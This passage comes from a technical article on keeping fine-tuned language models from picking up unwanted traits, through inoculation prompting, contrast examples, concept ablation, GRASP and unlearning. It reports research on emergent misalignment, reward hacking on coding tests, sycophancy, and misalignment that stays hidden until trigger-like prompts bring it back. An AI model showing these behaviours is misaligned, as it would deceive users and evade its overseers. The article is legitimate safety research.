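The small model of shared weights shows how this could happen. Let the log-odds of a right-leaning answer be −2 + w + c, where w applies to every prompt and c only to prompts that contain the request. If 88% of the training answers lean right, training stops when the log-odds reach 2, and any increase needed to get there is split between w and c.

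| Request in the training prompts | c before training | c after training | w after training | Right-leaning answers without the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 88% |
| The original model ignores it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The original model partly follows it | 2 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| The original model fully follows it | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12% |

A request prevents the shift completely only if the original model fully follows it. A request that the model ignores still prevents half of the shift, because training partly ties the slant to the presence of the request. Training could also tie behaviour that the developers want to the request in the same way.

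Experiments with misalignment partly support this. Tan and colleagues found that the training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, which contained insecure code, reward hacking, and eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but without mentioning faulty code, didn't help.

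In another test, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish when its prompt included "You are Bob." That sentence then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. A similar link between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

### Choosing the request

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a deliberately introduced spurious correlation. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the restaurant-review task described earlier, in which mentioning ambience goes with high scores in training and low scores in the test. With the best inoculation prompt, which stated that reviews about ambience score higher, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost to the correlation. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse, so here too developers would have to know which feature is spuriously correlated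 with the score.

Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that brought out more of it also protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, a base model learning to cheat on coding tests, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training. These prompts still reduced cheating after training, while unrelated instructions did much worse. The small model can't explain that difference, because it treats all ignored requests alike.

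The effect of an inoculation prompt's wording can also be hard to predict. In a test of sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Preliminary experiments in two settings suggested that protection weakens with longer training. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to follow requests for the unwanted behaviour.

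Safety training can also interfere. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to make the original model give it, perhaps because the model refused. The paper's alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developers first train to express the trait. They freeze this adapter while training a second one on the task, then remove the first.

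### When the suppressed trait returns

In the small model, restoring the request brings right-leaning answers back to 88% for any value of w. Real models show a similar pattern. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct during training on five kinds of harmful advice. On average, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious-assistant prompt from training.

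Few developers would tell a deployed assistant to be malicious, so innocent prompts that have the same effect are a bigger concern. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models inoculated against it. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same for "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" in an inoculated GPT-4.1. That prompt did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

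Inoculation can even make a trait stronger in some contexts. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, each in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for that format. Inoculation worked in nine of ten runs, and those models almost never made the claim without a system prompt. But with the inoculation prompt, they made it nearly 100% of the time. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the claim back at substantial rates, which varied widely between runs.

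*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) includes an invented token in the request. Every related cue in its tests raised misalignment, even though none contained the token.

The problem is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* compared copies of GPT-4.1 trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, the copy trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. The copy trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under the harmless or opposite prompts. This kind of training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

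*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a trigger and tests whether further training can remove its effect. This training teaches the model to answer as it would without the prompt, even when the prompt is present.

### Clean examples under ordinary prompts

If every training prompt contains the request, no example shows the wanted behaviour under an ordinary prompt. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore combined inoculation with contrast examples. They kept the request on examples that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait, and used a variety of ordinary prompts for a small clean set that shows only the wanted trait. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training.

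Suppose that 12% of the clean examples in the small model lean right, the same rate as in the original model's answers. The log-odds without the request must then stay at −2, so training settles at w = 0 and c = 4, even if the request has no effect on the original model.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested their method on six pairs of traits, including French with capital letters and technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For all six pairs, it left less of the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts than plain inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples equally often but with the request still attached helped less, so the ordinary prompts contributed to the gain.

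Mistakenly putting examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set made the trait more common, but mistakenly inoculating clean examples made little difference. It is therefore safer to keep doubtful examples out of the clean set. The researchers wrote the clean and mixed answers in matched pairs, so they didn't test how well anyone could find clean examples in real data, where a classifier might miss the subtlest cases of the trait.

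The model also still showed the unwanted trait when asked for it. Replacing half of the inoculated answers with clean ones roughly halved how strongly it did so.

### Removing a concept during training

Developers can also leave the answers and prompts alone and restrict what training can change. A KL penalty does this in a general way, but it doesn't single out the correlate. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does. The researchers first find a direction d in the model's internal activity that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they replace each activity vector h with

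h − (h · d) d,

where d has length 1. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers can't use the concept while it is missing, so training has no reason to make them rely on it more. After training, the concept is available again.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe preventative steering as a related method. It adds a direction for the unwanted trait during training and removes that direction afterwards. Like an inoculation prompt, it supplies the trait from outside the weights, so they needn't change to produce it.

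Concept ablation needs labels because someone has to decide which directions represent the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, a method that instead looks for the direction in the weight changes.

### How GRASP works

GRASP stands for "gradient projection of associated spurious patterns". It has three steps.

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way and save the change in each weight matrix.
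2. Find the leading singular direction of each change. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. Each term measures how much of the pattern v an input contains and adds a proportional amount of the pattern u to the output. The leading term has the largest σ.
3. Discard the first run's weights and start again from the original model. At every training step, replace each matrix's gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ, using the u and v from the second step.

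If the ordinary change to a 2 by 2 matrix has 5 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its leading direction connects the first input to the first output. When a gradient in the second run has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), GRASP replaces the 3 with 0 and leaves the other three entries unchanged, so the model can still learn the task from them.

The projection blocks changes along the direction but doesn't delete what the original weights contain there. In the tax-policy example, the weight would stay at 0.5.

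Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales gradients using running averages and so could bring back some of the blocked change. They checked for this in the medical experiment, where the leading direction's share of the size of a typical weight change was 0.72 after ordinary training and 0.015 after GRASP.

### Why the leading direction should be the spurious one

GRASP relies on three assumptions.

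- **The spurious trait is coherent.** It pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, so its contributions add up. This is plausible when one outlook colours the whole dataset.
- **The task is complex.** Its contribution is spread over many directions, such as mortgages, pensions and tax, so none of them dominates. Blocking one direction then costs little of the task.
- **The spurious trait is surprising.** The original model doesn't expect it to accompany the task, so training must make a large change to teach the link.

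Gilligan-Lee and colleagues turn these assumptions into a theorem. Let a be the average size of the spurious push, m the size of the average task push, and r the number of directions over which the task is evenly spread. The overlap between the leading direction and the spurious one, where 1 is a perfect match, is then at least

1 − 2m/(a√r),

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the spurious push is twice as large as the task push and the task uses 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.8. If the task uses only one direction, the formula gives 0 and guarantees nothing.

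The weight changes in the medical and finance experiments were suitable for GRASP because one direction dominated them. That direction accounted for 60% and 63% of the variance on average, and its singular value was more than twice the next one. But a dominant direction could also come from something the developers want. If every training answer had to follow an unfamiliar legal format, GRASP might block the format because it would be coherent and surprising.

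GRASP could also miss a correlate that the original model already predicted. For example, if the model had learned in pretraining that warm people rarely correct others, training it on warm answers that never correct the user would produce little surprise. The researchers suggest inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether to remove them. Someone must still interpret the correlate, but they don't have to name it before training.

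### Results on code, medicine and finance

The first test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code. The target behaviour was writing insecure code in response to 1,000 new prompts, and the unwanted behaviour was giving misaligned answers to general questions. The misalignment figures below exclude incoherent answers.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on the coding task |
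|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, one epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, two epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, two epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

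The labelled variant used the same projection as GRASP but took its direction from the difference between aligned and misaligned answers. With this variant, misalignment returned in the second epoch (pass through the training data), which the researchers attribute to the model finding other directions in which to encode the trait. With GRASP, misalignment didn't return, even in a third epoch.

The ordinary run lasted about two epochs, and after the same amount of training GRASP did worse on the coding task. It needed a third epoch to come close, and it also requires the ordinary run to supply the directions. GRASP's 0.0% misalignment rate comes from 800 answers, so if they are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. With incoherent answers included, ordinary fine-tuning gave 59.1% misaligned answers and GRASP still gave none. Most of the misaligned answers after ordinary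 fine-tuning were therefore also incoherent, so GRASP may have prevented general damage as well as a bad persona.

In the medical test, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% (roughly 20 to 4 answers out of 800) and left the score for the trained style of advice at 2.28.

For the Reddit finance data, GRASP reduced the political drift from +0.137 to +0.061. Removing a direction from the model's activity reduced the drift to +0.123 when done during training and to +0.080 when done while the model answered. GRASP also raised the score for financial substance from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5. But the original model scored 1.69, so a developer who wanted better financial advice would have done best not to fine-tune on this data.

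The judge gave 1 to a right-leaning answer, 0 to a left-leaning one and 0.5 to a neutral or mixed one, so the drift could come partly from left-leaning answers becoming neutral rather than right-leaning. In that case, GRASP partly preserved the original model's leftward lean. GPT-4o also selected the right-leaning documents and scored the answers, so any bias in how it classifies text as right-leaning would affect both the selection and the scores.

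The medical and finance tests used a model with only 1.5 billion weights, and all three tests relied on language models as judges. Human ratings and a larger model trained on naturally slanted data would give better evidence that GRASP works outside the insecure-code experiment.

### Testing before release

A developer who doesn't know the correlate can still test for its effects. The questions should include topics far from the training data, since answers on nearby topics may change for legitimate reasons. Some questions should also imitate the training data's format or setting, because misbehaviour can stay hidden without those cues.

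Detecting rare misaligned behaviour takes many samples. After later chat training, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the Python-string test. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers would contain no misaligned ones about 66% of the time, and it would take about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Kwon and colleagues suggest a way to choose the prompts. They recorded an inoculated model's internal activity just before it began to answer under each of many system prompts, then compared it with the average activity for the training examples. Prompts with more similar activity brought back more misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two sizes of Qwen2.5. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted it less well (0.67 and 0.51). When the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters, textual similarity did not help predict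 its return, while similarity in internal activity gave correlations of at least 0.90.

The method needs access to the model's internal activity, and the evidence is only correlational. But the model doesn't have to write answers, and no judge has to score them, so a developer could compare thousands of prompts with little compute and then properly test the most similar ones.

The results also need to be compared with those of a neutral fine-tune, which is a copy of the model trained on similar data without the suspected correlate. If no correlate is suspected, the neutral fine-tune can use harmless data of the same size and format. Suppose fine-tuning on financial advice raises right-leaning answers about crime from 11% to 18%, and neutral fine-tuning raises them to 16%. Only 2 of the 7 points are specific to the financial advice. With 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of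 that difference is about 1.7 points, so those 2 points could be due to chance.

### Couplings that only further training reveals

Testing a model can miss behaviour that appears only after further fine-tuning. In the coupling experiments, the model trained on text about Ducky never discouraged friendships until it was fine-tuned to explain science like a rubber duck. Hahm and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under a range of fine-tuning conditions.

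A developer could fine-tune separate copies of a model for likely uses, such as a friendly tutor or a sales assistant, and test each copy for changes in behaviours that the training didn't target. Repeating the fine-tuning on a model trained without the documents suspected of causing a change would show whether they caused it. The number of checks grows quickly with the number of behaviours. For 50 behaviours, training each one separately and testing for the other 49 takes 50 training runs and 2,450 comparisons.

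Prompting and steering can serve as a first check for a coupling, since both brought out the second behaviour in the coupling experiments and neither requires further training. A negative result from either method wouldn't rule out a coupling, because fine-tuning often had a stronger effect.

Once developers know about a coupling, they may be able to remove it by unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing certain answers. Hahm and colleagues used a method called negative preference optimisation. For each unwanted answer, it minimises

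−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π/π_ref)),

where π is the answer's current probability and π_ref its probability before unlearning. The loss falls as the answer becomes less likely, but the push also weakens. With β at 1, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets only 18% of the initial push. This makes the method less likely to damage the rest of the model than one that keeps pushing at full strength.

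The researchers applied it to 1,000 questions and answers that showed each character's second behaviour, then trained the model on the first behaviour. The model still learned the first behaviour, and the second appeared in 0% of answers for all three characters.

The researchers had to know the second behaviour in advance to write those 1,000 examples, so they call the result a proof of principle. For Ducky, a developer would have to suspect that a science tutor might turn users against their friends before they could collect the answers to unlearn.
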